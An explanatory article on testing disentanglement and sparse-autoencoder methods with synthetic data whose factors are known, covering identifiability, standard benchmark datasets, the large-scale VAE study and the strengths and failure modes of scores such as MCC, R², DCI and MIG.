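# Testing disentanglement methods on synthetic data, and judging imperfect matches on real data

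## What does it mean to recover the factors behind data?

Disentanglement means trying to split data, or the internal activity of a neural network, into parts that each represent one underlying factor. For example, a picture of a shape varies with the shape's position, size and colour. A disentanglement method aims to turn the picture's thousands of pixel values into a short list of numbers, with one that depends only on position, another only on size and another only on colour. The idea comes from representation learning, the branch of machine learning that converts raw data into more useful forms, and researchers now use closely related ideas to study the inner workings of language models. Researchers test their methods on synthetic data, where they chose the factors themselves, and then apply them to real data, where they have no list of correct factors to check against.

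In the usual account of where data come from, a random process draws a vector of true factors z = (z₁, …, z_d), and a function g turns that vector into an observation, x = g(z). For the picture, z holds position, size and colour, and g is the drawing program. The method receives only x and trains an encoder f, which returns a vector of learned units, f(x). Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019) point out in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the field has no single accepted definition of disentanglement, but that most definitions share the intuition that a change in a single factor should change a single unit.

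### How close counts as the same answer

No method can recover the factors z exactly, because the images don't determine whether position comes before size in the list, or whether position increases to the left or to the right. Researchers therefore choose an equivalence class, which is a set of changes to z that they agree to ignore. *Who Guards the Guardians?* (Joshi, Saulus et al., 2026) defines an encoder f as identifying the factors up to a class if f(g(z)) = h(z) for some h in that class, where g maps factors to observations and f maps observations to learned units. Three classes cover most of the literature.

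The strictest definition of recovery allows only reordering and rescaling, so h(z) = PDz, where P is a permutation matrix and D is a diagonal matrix of scale factors. In the picture example, the units might be (−2 × size, 0.5 × colour, 3 × position). The user doesn't recover the factors' names, signs or units of measurement. Someone has to look at examples to find out which factor each unit represents, but can then use each unit as a measure of its factor, since equal steps in the unit correspond to equal steps in the factor.

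A looser class allows a separate invertible function of each factor, so one unit might be the logarithm of size and another the cube of position. Each unit still belongs to one factor, but equal steps in the unit no longer correspond to equal steps in the factor. If position is measured from the centre of the frame, a step of 0.1 in its cube is a large movement near the centre and a small one near the edge. A smooth invertible function still preserves the order of the values or reverses it. Some theorems do not guarantee even this. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) describes models that recover only the square of each factor. If the factor is position measured from the centre, its square does not distinguish left from right.

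The loosest of the three allows any invertible linear mix of the factors, h(z) = Az + b. One unit might encode position plus size, and another position minus size. The mix preserves all the information, so a user with labels can recover position by linear regression. Without labels, though, the representation does not serve the purpose of disentanglement, because no unit represents a single property and changing one unit changes several properties of the picture at once.

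Identifiability means that the data and the stated assumptions determine the factors up to the chosen class. It is a property of the model and its assumptions, as Hyvärinen and colleagues stress, so a better training algorithm cannot make an unidentifiable model identifiable.

### Why data alone cannot fix the axes

Suppose that the drawing program uses only two factors, position z₁ and size z₂, and draws each independently from a standard Gaussian distribution (mean 0, variance 1). Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

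u₁ = (z₁ + z₂)/√2  and  u₂ = (z₂ − z₁)/√2.

A high u₁ means "far right and large", and a high u₂ means "far left and large". Both have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the variance of z₂ minus half the variance of z₁, which is zero, and jointly Gaussian variables with zero covariance are independent. The pair (u₁, u₂) therefore has exactly the same distribution as (z₁, z₂). The same result follows from the joint density of z₁ and z₂, (1/2π) exp(−(z₁² + z₂²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. The rotation preserves that distance, since u₁² + u₂² = z₁² + z₂².

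A second drawing program could sample u₁ and u₂, compute the position as (u₁ − u₂)/√2 and the size as (u₁ + u₂)/√2, and draw the same shape. It would produce every picture exactly as often as the original program does, so we could not tell the programs apart even with infinitely many pictures. An encoder that returns u₁ and u₂ therefore fits the data as well as one that returns position and size. Yet both u₁ and u₂ change when only the position does. If the shape moves right by one unit at constant size, u₁ rises by 0.71 and u₂ falls by 0.71. The formulas above rotate the two factors by 45 degrees, but that angle was arbitrary, so there are infinitely many such programs.

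When g is linear, counting unknowns gives the same result. The distribution of a centred Gaussian vector depends only on its variances and covariances. Two observed variables give three such numbers, two variances and one covariance, but the matrix that mixed the two factors has four entries, so one number, the angle, remains undetermined.

When the mixing is linear, independence can't identify Gaussian factors of equal variance, because rotating them gives coordinates that are also independent. Two independent uniform factors, however, fill a square, and a 45-degree rotation turns the square into a diamond. At the diamond's top corner the horizontal coordinate can only be zero, so the rotated coordinates are dependent, and a method that searches for independent coordinates can reject them. Independent component analysis (ICA) uses this to recover independent, non-Gaussian factors from a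 linear mix, up to order, sign and scale.

This escape no longer works once g can be nonlinear. In 1952 Georges Darmois showed how to construct, from any two variables, a new variable independent of the first. Almost any function of the data can therefore pass as an "independent factor" when paired with a suitable partner. Locatello and colleagues proved a version for disentanglement. For two or more independent factors z with any density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps h such that h(z) has the same distribution as z, while every coordinate of h(z) changes with every coordinate of z almost everywhere. Their proof reuses the rotation. It replaces each factor by its percentile, replaces each percentile by the standard Gaussian value at that percentile, rotates the resulting Gaussian vector with a matrix that has no zero entries, and then undoes the two replacements. The replacements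 treat each factor separately and the rotation preserves the Gaussian, so the result has the original distribution but mixes all the factors, even if they are uniform. The theorem covers only independent factors, though Locatello and colleagues expected something similar for dependent ones.

A method that learns from unlabelled observations can disentangle the factors behind them only if it makes assumptions about both the model and the data. The assumptions about the model single out one set of solutions, and the assumptions about the data are needed for those solutions to be the true ones. Experiments on more than 12,000 trained models gave no evidence that the methods of the time met these requirements reliably.

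### Assumptions that restore identifiability

Several kinds of assumption make the factors recoverable, each up to its own equivalence class. One kind concerns time. If the pictures are frames of a film, and each factor changes over time independently of the others, then different factors must be independent across every pair of moments as well as within a frame. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that this can determine the factors up to order and a monotonic function of each. An observed side variable, such as a label that shifts the distribution of every factor, can also make recovery possible. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) proves recovery up to a separate function of each factor followed by a linear mix, and the mix often reduces to a reordering if the label changes more than the factors' means.

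Other assumptions restrict g itself. *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022) assumes sparsity, roughly that each factor influences only some of the observed variables, and shows that the factors can then be recovered up to reordering and a separate invertible function of each. In *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) assume that the network's decoder, which maps learned units back to data, nearly preserves distances. Separate training runs then agree up to a rotation, a reflection or a shift, within a tolerance, and ICA removes most of the remaining ambiguity. To conclude that the runs agree on the true factors, Nelson and colleagues need a similar assumption about the process that made the data.

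Researchers can build these conditions into synthetic data, but they mostly have to guess whether real data meets them. If a proof assumes these conditions, its conclusions about real data are only as reliable as that guess.

### Variational autoencoders for images

Most of the classic work on images uses the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder turns an image x into a Gaussian distribution q(z|x) over the learned units, with a mean and a variance for each. A decoder tries to rebuild the image from a sample of that distribution. Training maximises

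E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term rewards good reconstruction. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution differs from another. It penalises the encoder for departing from a fixed prior p(z), usually a standard Gaussian with independent coordinates. The plain VAE has β = 1. The β-VAE sets β higher, which limits how much information the units can carry about each image, in the hope that the network will give each factor its own unit. Researchers usually take the encoder's means as the representation.

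The standard Gaussian prior is the distribution in the rotation example, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note, so it cannot favour one set of axes over another. If a VAE's axes do line up with position and size, the cause is the encoder's form, the architecture or the data.

### Sparse autoencoders and superposition

Work on language models mostly concerns activations, the vectors of numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. The two-step picture also applies to them. Squires and Ravikumar (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction*, treat concepts as hidden variables that generate the activation vector, so extracting concepts means identifying a generative model. In the simplest version, each concept, or feature, has a direction wᵢ, and the activation is a weighted sum of these directions, a = z₁w₁ + … + z_d w_d.

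A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) proposed that networks use this room to store more features, or factors, than they have dimensions, and called the arrangement superposition. They trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept only the two most important. When each was absent 90 per cent of the time, it kept all five, arranged as the corners of a pentagon.

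The drawback is interference, because reading along one direction also picks up its neighbours. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work out the smallest case in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two independent features, each equal to 1 with probability p and otherwise 0, share a single number a = z₁ − z₂. Taking the positive part of a as z₁ and the negative part as z₂ recovers both features unless both equal 1. With p = 0.05, both equal 1 on one input in 400, and the readout explains about 95 per cent of each feature's variance. The best linear readout explains 50 per cent, however rare the features are.

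A neuron that responds to several features is weak evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues illustrate this with two perpendicular feature directions rotated 45 degrees from the neuron axes. Both neurons respond to both features, even though the space has enough dimensions to represent the features without overlap.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo superposition by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, with the letter c for the learned units,

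c = σ(W_enc(a − b_dec) + b_enc)
â = W_dec c + b_dec
loss = ‖a − â‖² + λS(c).

W_enc and W_dec are learned matrices, b_enc and b_dec are learned offsets, and σ is a function that sets most units to zero. Each column of W_dec is one dictionary direction. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty S on having many active units. A common variant, the TopK SAE, drops the penalty and keeps only the k largest units. Some versions add a term to keep units from becoming permanently inactive. Because the number of units need not equal the number of true features, Joshi and colleagues extend their definition to require that some subset of the units recover some subset of the factors, ignoring the remaining units.

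Sparsity is meant to make an SAE's features identifiable, and dictionary learning theory gives a condition under which it does. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If the spark exceeds 2m, no vector has two different codes with at most m active units each, because the difference between the codes would be a dependence among at most 2m columns. *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) cites a proof that a TopK SAE with exact sparsity and zero reconstruction error satisfies this condition, and that its features are then unique up to reordering and scaling, but trained SAEs do not reach zero error.

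The pentagon's five directions lie in a plane, so any three are linearly dependent, but no two are parallel. The spark is therefore 3, and the condition holds only when one feature is active. With two active features, the code may not be unique. For example, one unit each of the first and second directions gives the same vector as 2.62 units of the first and 1.62 of the third. A penalty on the total size of the code would favor the pair with smaller coefficients, but a TopK rule with k = 2 does not favor either. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, proved more generally that for some dictionaries, two encoders can share the dictionary and reconstruct equally well, yet activate different units on the same input.

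### Mixed units and unstable units

A learned unit can therefore go wrong in two ways. It can mix factors, as u₁ mixes position and size, or it can be unstable, meaning that it does not reappear in a second training run with a different seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices). Nelson, Fumero and colleagues call agreement with the true factors structural identifiability and agreement between runs statistical identifiability.

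Either fault can occur without the other. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance, gives the same result on every run. But if large shapes tend to sit on the right, its leading direction will blend size and position. An SAE with 1,000 units for 5,000 true features has to leave most of them out, and two runs may pick different ones. Each unit may then match a single feature, while many units in one run have no counterpart in the other.

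Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello call agreement between runs a prerequisite for recovering any ground truth. This is true of a whole representation, since two runs that differ by more than the equivalence class allows cannot both have found the complete set of factors. But disagreement between runs does not show that any particular unit failed to recover a factor. Anyone can check agreement on any data by training a model twice and comparing the results, whereas detecting that a unit mixes several factors requires knowing what the factors were.

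## How is a test with known factors built and run?

Researchers can tell that a unit mixes several factors only if they know what the factors are, so they use synthetic data to test even methods meant for language models, such as the one in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025).

### From factors to a score

The researcher first chooses the factors, the values each can take and how often each combination occurs. A program then turns each combination into an observation. It might draw a picture, fill in a sentence template or, in tests of sparse autoencoders, add up directions chosen in advance to make an activation vector.

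The researcher trains the method on the observations without the factor values, then generates new examples, passes them through the encoder and compares the units with the factors. Controlling the generator makes precise comparisons possible. *Disentangling by Factorising* (Kim and Mnih, 2018) bases a score on batches of images that share the value of one factor and vary randomly in the others. If the images share a size, a unit that represents only size should have the same value for all of them.

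Locatello and colleagues, who trained the 12,000 models mentioned earlier, kept no separate test set. They drew training and evaluation images from the same generator to avoid the complication of overfitting. Each network trained on 64 images at a time for 300,000 steps, or 19.2 million images in all, but one of their datasets, dSprites, has only 737,280 different images. A network trained on dSprites therefore trained on each image about 26 times on average, and its score describes how it organises familiar images. Testing whether it can handle a new combination of size and position would require leaving some combinations out of training.

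The comparison also needs many labelled examples. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020) computed each score twice on the same models in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, an extended version of the study. The two computations ranked the models in much the same order with 10,000 examples, but agreed far less with 100.

Finally, the researcher repeats the whole procedure with other seeds and settings, because a single good run may be luck. Kim and Mnih used ten seeds per setting, and Locatello and colleagues used 50.

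### The standard images and a set of sentences

Matthey, Higgins and colleagues (2017) made *dSprites*, a set of small white shapes on a black background, as a "unit test" of disentanglement. Burgess and Kim (2018) made the *3D Shapes Dataset*, whose colour pictures show a solid object on a floor in front of a wall. For text, Zhang, Prokhorov and Shareghi (2021), in *Unsupervised Representation Disentanglement of Text*, built a set called YNOC from four facts about a person.

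| Dataset | Factors (number of values) | Size |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | shape (3), scale (6), orientation (40), horizontal position (32), vertical position (32) | 737,280 images |
| 3D Shapes | shape (4), scale (8), orientation (15), and the hues of the object, the wall and the floor (10 each) | 480,000 images |
| YNOC | year (10), name (40), occupation (20), city (30) | 720,000 sentences |

Both image sets contain every combination of values exactly once, so dSprites has 3 × 6 × 40 × 32 × 32 images. This makes the factors independent. In a randomly chosen image, for example, the object's size gives no information about its position. It also means that every image has a partner that differs from it in only one factor, so a researcher can isolate that factor's effect. Because neither set contains noise, the factors determine every pixel, and a network needs no units for anything else.

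Some factors are harder to recover than others. Kim and Mnih's models found position and scale in dSprites but struggled with orientation and shape. Kim and Mnih attribute the trouble with shape partly to using continuous units for a factor with three separate values. Symmetry probably makes orientation harder to recover, since a square looks the same after a quarter turn and an ellipse after a half turn.

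Locatello and colleagues made three less tidy versions of dSprites. In the first, the shapes have random colours. In the second, the background is random noise, and in the third it is a random patch of Edvard Munch's painting *The Scream*. The networks reconstructed the first two reasonably well, but they failed to reproduce the shape in the third.

The sentences in YNOC follow three templates, such as "in [year], [name] was a [occupation] in [city]". The four factors give 240,000 combinations, and the templates triple that number. The choice of template is a fifth source of variation, but it isn't listed as a factor. Zhang and colleagues gave most of their networks four units, so a network that used one for each factor would have had none left for the template. They also built a harder dataset in which each part of speech is a factor. Some factors in it can have no value, since a sentence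 may have no adjective, for example.

Each model was trained five times, with 20 per cent of the sentences held out for testing. A plain VAE used almost none of its units on YNOC, and the β-VAEs used only about one, so neither can have given each of the four factors its own unit. The differences between models were small compared with the variation between runs. A VAE that encourages sparse codes did well on YNOC but poorly on the harder dataset.

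### The 12,000-model study

Before 2019, researchers usually introduced a new method by showing that it outscored an older one on these image sets. Kim and Mnih's FactorVAE adds a penalty on total correlation, which measures how far the units are from being independent. On dSprites it scored about 0.82, against 0.73 for the β-VAE, with similar reconstruction quality. Both scores are averages over ten seeds at each method's best-scoring penalty strength. On 3D Shapes, the best run of each method scored a perfect 1.00, but across many seeds both methods struggled to separate shape from scale.

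Locatello and colleagues tested such comparisons on a much larger scale. They trained six methods, all VAEs with different penalties, each at six penalty strengths, with 50 seeds, on seven datasets, for a total of 12,600 models. Every model had the same kind of network, with ten units, and they fixed the design in advance.

The scores of the six methods overlapped heavily, and no method was consistently better than the others. A run with a poor penalty strength often beat a run with a good one because of its random seed.

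To separate these influences, they tried to predict each model's score from its training conditions. On average, the objective (which of the six methods the model used) explained 37 per cent of the variance in scores. The objective and the penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the seed accounted for the rest. But these shares varied widely. For one of the scores, the two together explained 4 per cent of the variance on a set of car images and 93 per cent on the *Scream* images. The shares also depend on the design, since a wider range of strengths would probably have increased the share that strength explains.

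A large effect of the seed would matter less if users could recognise the good runs. Locatello and colleagues tested whether quantities that anyone can compute without the true factors, such as the reconstruction error, correlated with the disentanglement scores. They found some correlations but no clear pattern.

They also tested whether good settings carry over from one dataset to another. They picked the setting that scored best on one dataset, trained it with a new seed, and compared the result with a randomly chosen model. On the same dataset and with the same score, the chosen setting did at least as well 80.7 per cent of the time, so even a user who knew that dataset's true factors would have done worse than a randomly chosen model about one time in five. The figure fell to 59.3 per cent on a different dataset, and to 54.9 per cent, little better than chance, when the score was different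 as well. The extended version added an eighth dataset, MPI3D, which shows a real robotic arm, and gave similar figures.

The penalties made the units less correlated when the researchers sampled from the encoder's distributions. But the means of those distributions serve as the representation, and with most methods a stronger penalty made the means *more* correlated. Models with higher scores also did not reliably show one hoped-for benefit of disentanglement, needing fewer labelled examples to learn a simple task, although Locatello and colleagues caution that few of their models were well disentangled to begin with.

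### What later work changed

The study varied the penalty but kept the network fixed, and some later gains came from changing the network. *Learning Disentangled Discrete Representations* (2023) replaced the Gaussian units with discrete ones and improved the result in 31 of 36 comparisons. In one of its experiments, even the best-scoring Gaussian representations were rotated relative to the true factors. Discrete units make such rotations harder, because turning a grid of fixed values by 45 degrees moves most of its points off the grid. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* (2023) limited each unit to ten values and reported large, consistent gains. In *Disentanglement with Factor Quantized Variational Autoencoders* (2024), a similar method separated the factors of 3D Shapes more cleanly than an earlier one, but its units still missed some of the factors' values.

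Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, prove that factors are identifiable up to reordering and a separate function of each if they have orthogonal effects on the observation and some further technical conditions hold. Orthogonal effects means that if a and b are the changes in the pixels caused by small changes in two different factors, then a · b = 0. The factors need not be independent, as long as every combination of their values can occur.

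For example, the rotated factors from the previous section have effects (a + b)/√2 and (b − a)/√2 on the picture. The dot product of these effects is (|b|² − |a|²)/2, so the rotated factors violate the assumption unless position and size have equally large effects on the pixels. If they do, and the original factors fill a square, the rotated factors fill a diamond. Some combinations then never occur, so the other condition excludes the rotated factors.

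This result is consistent with Locatello and colleagues' theorem, which rules out unsupervised disentanglement only without assumptions about the data. Orthogonal effects are such an assumption. Simon and colleagues nevertheless present their result as a challenge to the claim that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible. The standard image sets partly satisfy the assumption. They contain all combinations of factors by design, and in 3D Shapes the hues of the floor, the wall and the object mostly affect different pixels, so their effects are nearly orthogonal. Scale and shape both change the object's outline, which may be why Kim and Mnih's models struggled to separate them. The proof assumes factors that vary smoothly, so it does not directly cover shape.

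*From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) generates sentences from a grammar with known concepts, which are uncorrelated by default. To correlate two concepts, it includes more examples in which they occur together. Researchers can then test a method with and without the correlation while keeping everything else the same. The extended version of the 12,000-model study also mentions methods that use a few labels, and a heuristic that selects settings by how stable their results are.

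### What a result can establish

A test with known factors can show whether a method recovers those factors under the conditions tested, including the network, the settings and the number of seeds. If nearly every seed succeeds, a user can rely on the method under the same conditions. If one seed succeeds and many fail, the test shows only that a good solution exists and that training sometimes finds it.

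Failures on such data are informative because the conditions are so favourable. If a method often confuses shape with scale when the two are independent and there is no noise, there is little reason to trust it on messier data. The method might still work with a different network, as the results with discrete units suggest. Locatello and colleagues note similar limits to their own findings, since they tested only images and convolutional networks, with a few independent factors whose values were all equally common.

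Known factors can also help to explain a failure. If two runs of the same method reach the same loss but only one recovers the factors, the objective does not favour the right answer, and longer training is unlikely to help. If the failed run has a worse loss, the problem may be the optimisation, which a different learning rate or more training might fix.

### Tuning on the true factors

The greatest risk in this design is that researchers use the true factors to choose a method's settings. Locatello and colleagues argue against this practice. Users of the method won't know the true factors, so they can't choose settings the same way. Anyone who does have labels for the factors could also train on them, so the fair comparison would be with methods trained on labels.

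Reporting only a method's best run can inflate its score considerably. Suppose a method's scores across random seeds roughly follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.10. The best of ten runs will score about 0.85 on average, and the best of 50 about 0.92. A researcher who ran a new method 50 times and an old one ten times, and reported the best run of each, would on average find an improvement of about 0.07 even if the two methods were equally good.

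A partial remedy is to retrain the chosen settings with new seeds. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* selected its best configurations using two seeds and then ran five more, so that a lucky run in the first stage could not inflate the final result. But if the selection depends on the true factors, the settings may still be better than a user could have found without them. *Soft-Constrained Optimization of Latent Space in Variational Autoencoders* (2026) trained every model with ten seeds and, for each family of models, reported the seed with the lowest reconstruction error. The paper describes this as a best-case protocol and treats it as a limitation. A user could apply the same rule to real data, though the 12,000-model study gives little reason to think it finds the best-disentangled run.

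Knowledge of the factors can also influence a test in less obvious ways. *Disentanglement via Latent Quantization* gave every network twice as many units as there were true factors, which would be impossible with real data, where the number of factors is unknown. A stricter test would fix such choices beforehand, or make them by a rule that uses only the observations, and then report the scores of all the seeds. If the researcher uses labels, the report should include the number of labels and the score of a method trained directly on them.

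## How is the match scored, and when does the score mislead?

A disentanglement score compares two tables that describe the same n test examples. One has a column for each of the d true factors, and the other has a column for each of the m learned units. Ideally, each factor would have one unit that depends on it alone. Researchers measure the distance from this ideal in several ways, which can disagree completely about the same encoder. Joshi and colleagues reviewed 62 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 on nonlinear ICA and on causal representation learning, which allows the factors to influence one another. Of these, 25 used the mean correlation coefficient, nine used R², two used DCI, and none used the mutual information gap, which comes from work on VAEs.

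### Correlation with the best-matching unit

To compute the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), a researcher first finds the correlation of every factor with every unit, and then looks for the pairing with the highest average. *Identifying Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations from Multi-Node Interventions* (2023) gives the formula for equal numbers of factors and units:

MCC = max over π of (1/d) Σⱼ |corr(zⱼ, u_π(j))|,

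where π assigns a different unit to each factor. Ten factors and ten units allow 3.6 million assignments, but the Hungarian algorithm finds the best one without trying them all. Because of the absolute value, a unit that decreases as its factor increases counts as a good match.

In the rotation example, the units u₁ and u₂ mix position and size equally. All four correlations have a magnitude of 0.71, so the MCC is 0.71. That looks like a fairly good match, but neither unit represents a single property. Units that mix four independent factors in equal proportions have an MCC of 0.5.

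MCC usually uses Pearson correlation, which measures how close a relationship is to a straight line, so it tests for recovery up to reordering and rescaling. If the factors are Gaussian and each unit is the cube of one factor, the MCC is only 0.77, barely above the score of the mixed units. Spearman correlation compares ranks, so it gives the cubes a perfect score, and *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) uses it for this reason. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which also uses MCC to compare training runs with each other, describes the score as unaffected by separate transformations of the components, but with Pearson correlation this is true only if the transformations are linear.

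Neither correlation detects a relationship that goes down and then up. For example, if a factor is symmetric around zero, its correlation with its own square is zero. *Continual Learning of Nonlinear Independent Representations* (2024) handles nonlinear relationships by training a small network on half of the data to predict one member of each matched pair from the other, then computing the correlation on the remaining half.

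### Prediction from all the units

R² measures how well all the units together predict a factor. The researcher fits a linear regression for each factor and computes

R²ⱼ = 1 − Σ(zⱼ − ẑⱼ)² / Σ(zⱼ − z̄ⱼ)²,

where ẑⱼ is the prediction, z̄ⱼ is the factor's mean and the sums run over examples, preferably ones that the regression did not see. The final score is the average over factors. Since a regression can undo any invertible linear mix, R² targets the loosest of the three equivalence classes, and the rotated units score a perfect 1.

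A large gap between R² and MCC therefore suggests mixing, but the two are on different scales. A unit that correlates at 0.8 with its factor explains 64 per cent of the factor's variance, so MCC should be compared with R, the square root of R². *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* orders the three as MCC ≤ R ≤ R², but the last inequality should be reversed, because squaring a number between 0 and 1 makes it smaller.

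### Importance: DCI

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed three separate scores, for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI). The researcher trains a predictor, or probe, for each factor and records the importance aᵢⱼ of unit i for predicting factor j. If the probe is a lasso, a linear regression that pushes small weights to zero, the importance is the size of the weight. If it is a random forest, which averages many decision trees, the importance is the share of the trees' splits that use the unit. The disentanglement of unit i is then

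Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ pᵢⱼ log_d pᵢⱼ,  with pᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₖ aᵢₖ.

A unit's disentanglement score is one minus the entropy of its importances. It equals 1 if the unit matters for only one factor and 0 if it matters equally for all of them. The overall disentanglement D is the average of these scores, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance. Completeness applies the same calculation to each factor's column, with logarithms to base m, and shows whether a single unit carries the factor. Informativeness measures how accurate the probes' predictions are.

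Here is a small example with three units and three factors.

| | Position | Size | Colour | Dᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.64 |
| Unit 2 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.22 |
| Unit 3 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

For unit 1, the term for position is 0.90 × log₃ 0.90 = −0.086, and the terms for size and colour are each 0.05 × log₃ 0.05 = −0.136. Adding all three to 1 gives unit 1 a score of 0.64. The units have equal total importance, so D is the plain average of their scores, 0.36. Completeness is also 0.36, because the table is symmetric.

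Unit 1 is almost entirely about position, yet it loses more than a third of the score, and the two small importances cause three quarters of the loss. If the other two factors split the remainder evenly, Dᵢ is 0.94 when the main factor's share is 0.99, 0.79 when it is 0.95, and 0.42 when it is 0.80. A unit with a main share of 0.90 and the rest spread evenly scores 0.64 with three factors but 0.76 with ten, so D values from datasets with different numbers of factors aren't directly comparable.

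The choice of probe can matter even more. Eastwood and Williams scored several models on pictures of a teapot. With the lasso, the β-VAE scored 0.66 for disentanglement and the plain VAE scored 0.67. With the random forest, the β-VAE scored 0.90 and the plain VAE scored 0.86, so changing the probe reversed their ranking.

*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) shows what perfect DCI scores guarantee when there are as many units as factors. If all three scores are perfect with a linear probe, the units recover the standardised factors up to order and sign. With a nonlinear probe, they recover the factors up to order and an invertible function applied to each factor separately, provided that the probe is invertible and smooth and that a unit's importance is zero only when the probe ignores it. Both results require all three scores to be perfect, so a high D alone guarantees much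 less.

### Information: the mutual information gap

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*, avoided probes by using mutual information, I(u; z), which is the amount by which knowing a unit reduces uncertainty about a factor. The mutual information gap (MIG) is

MIG = (1/d) Σⱼ [I(u₍₁₎; zⱼ) − I(u₍₂₎; zⱼ)] / H(zⱼ),

where u₍₁₎ and u₍₂₎ are the units with the most and second-most information about factor j, and H(zⱼ) is the factor's entropy, the most information that any unit could have about it. The rotated units u₁ and u₂ are equally informative about position, so the gap is zero.

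The gap is also zero when two units are copies of each other. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, confirmed that MIG is 0 for a representation with two identical units for every factor, although each unit depends on only one factor. MIG can also be too high. If one unit takes a different value for each of the 18 combinations of shape and scale in dSprites, and no other unit carries information about either, the gap is as large as possible for both factors, even though the unit mixes them completely.

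Researchers estimate the information by sorting the values into bins. Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 examples and 20 bins. Carbonneau and colleagues found that scores based on binning penalise strongly nonlinear units, even when each represents one factor perfectly, because most examples fall into a few bins.

The next table gives the scores for two encoders of two independent Gaussian factors, with unlimited data. One mixes the factors by the 45-degree rotation, and the other cubes each factor.

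| Score | Changes it is meant to ignore | Rotated units | Cubed units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCC, Pearson | reordering and rescaling | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| MCC, Spearman | reordering and a monotonic function of each factor | 0.69 | 1 |
| R², linear | any invertible linear mix | 1 | 0.60 |
| DCI disentanglement, nonlinear probe | reordering and a separate invertible function of each factor | 0 | 1 |
| MIG | reordering and a separate invertible function of each factor | 0 | 1, or less after binning |

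The rotated units rank above the cubed ones by R² but below them by every other score. So a researcher has to decide what counts as the same answer before choosing a score.

### Directions and activations

Tests of sparse autoencoders often match directions instead of values. Each planted feature has a known direction wⱼ, and each learned unit has a direction vᵢ in the autoencoder's dictionary. The researcher replaces the correlation with the cosine similarity, wⱼ · vᵢ / (‖wⱼ‖ ‖vᵢ‖), and averages over matched pairs as before. Some papers drop the one-to-one rule and give each feature its best match, so two features can share a unit. This often changes the score only a little. When *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared dictionaries from different seeds, the best-match average was only slightly higher than the one-to-one average.

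A high cosine shows that the dictionary contains the right direction, but not that the encoder activates the unit when the feature is present. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, measured how often the encoder fails in this way, using a small network that stored 22 features in eight dimensions. Bal counted a feature as recovered if some unit's direction had an absolute cosine of at least 0.90 with it. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of the 22 recovered features had a matched unit that never fired when the feature was present. In a degraded SAE, 17 of 22 did.

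Superposition explains the failures in the well-trained SAE. Two features can share a dimension by pointing in opposite directions. Because the score ignores sign, a unit aligned with one of these features counts as a perfect match for both, even though it fires for only one.

In a space this small, some features can also reach the 0.90 threshold by chance. Bal's SAEs had 128 units, and 128 random directions in eight dimensions would match about 11 per cent of the features. One TopK SAE with k = 13 recovered 11 per cent, no better than chance, whereas the version with k = 4 recovered them all.

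An average cosine can hide how few features are recovered well. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026), the median feature's best cosine averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the settings, but at most 4 per cent of the features reached the paper's threshold of 0.95 in any setting.

*Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) evaluates activations directly with an F1 score, which combines how often a unit's feature is present when the unit fires with how often the unit fires when its feature is present. The paper chooses the matching on one set of examples and keeps it fixed for the evaluation. MCC computed on activations also tests the encoder, and unlike F1, it accounts for activation strength.

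### Correlated factors

A poor score can result from a flaw in the encoder or in the scoring method. To rule out the first explanation, Joshi and colleagues built encoders by hand. They drew the factor values at random and calculated the units from them with a formula, usually for five factors and 1,000 examples. Because they knew exactly how each unit depended on the factors, they could attribute any wrong score to the scoring method.

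Their first test varied the correlation ρ between factors while keeping the encoder fixed. In one of their derivations, the units are z₁ + εz₂ and εz₁ + z₂, with ε between 0 and 1. Each unit's correlation with its main factor is

(1 + ερ) / √(1 + ε² + 2ερ).

For ε = 0.5, the correlation between a mixed unit and its main factor is 0.89 when the factors are independent and 0.99 when ρ = 0.9. The units are equally mixed in both cases, but if large shapes nearly always sit on the right, position plus half the size is nearly the same quantity as position. In the experiments, the MCC of mixed encoders rose to as much as 0.97.

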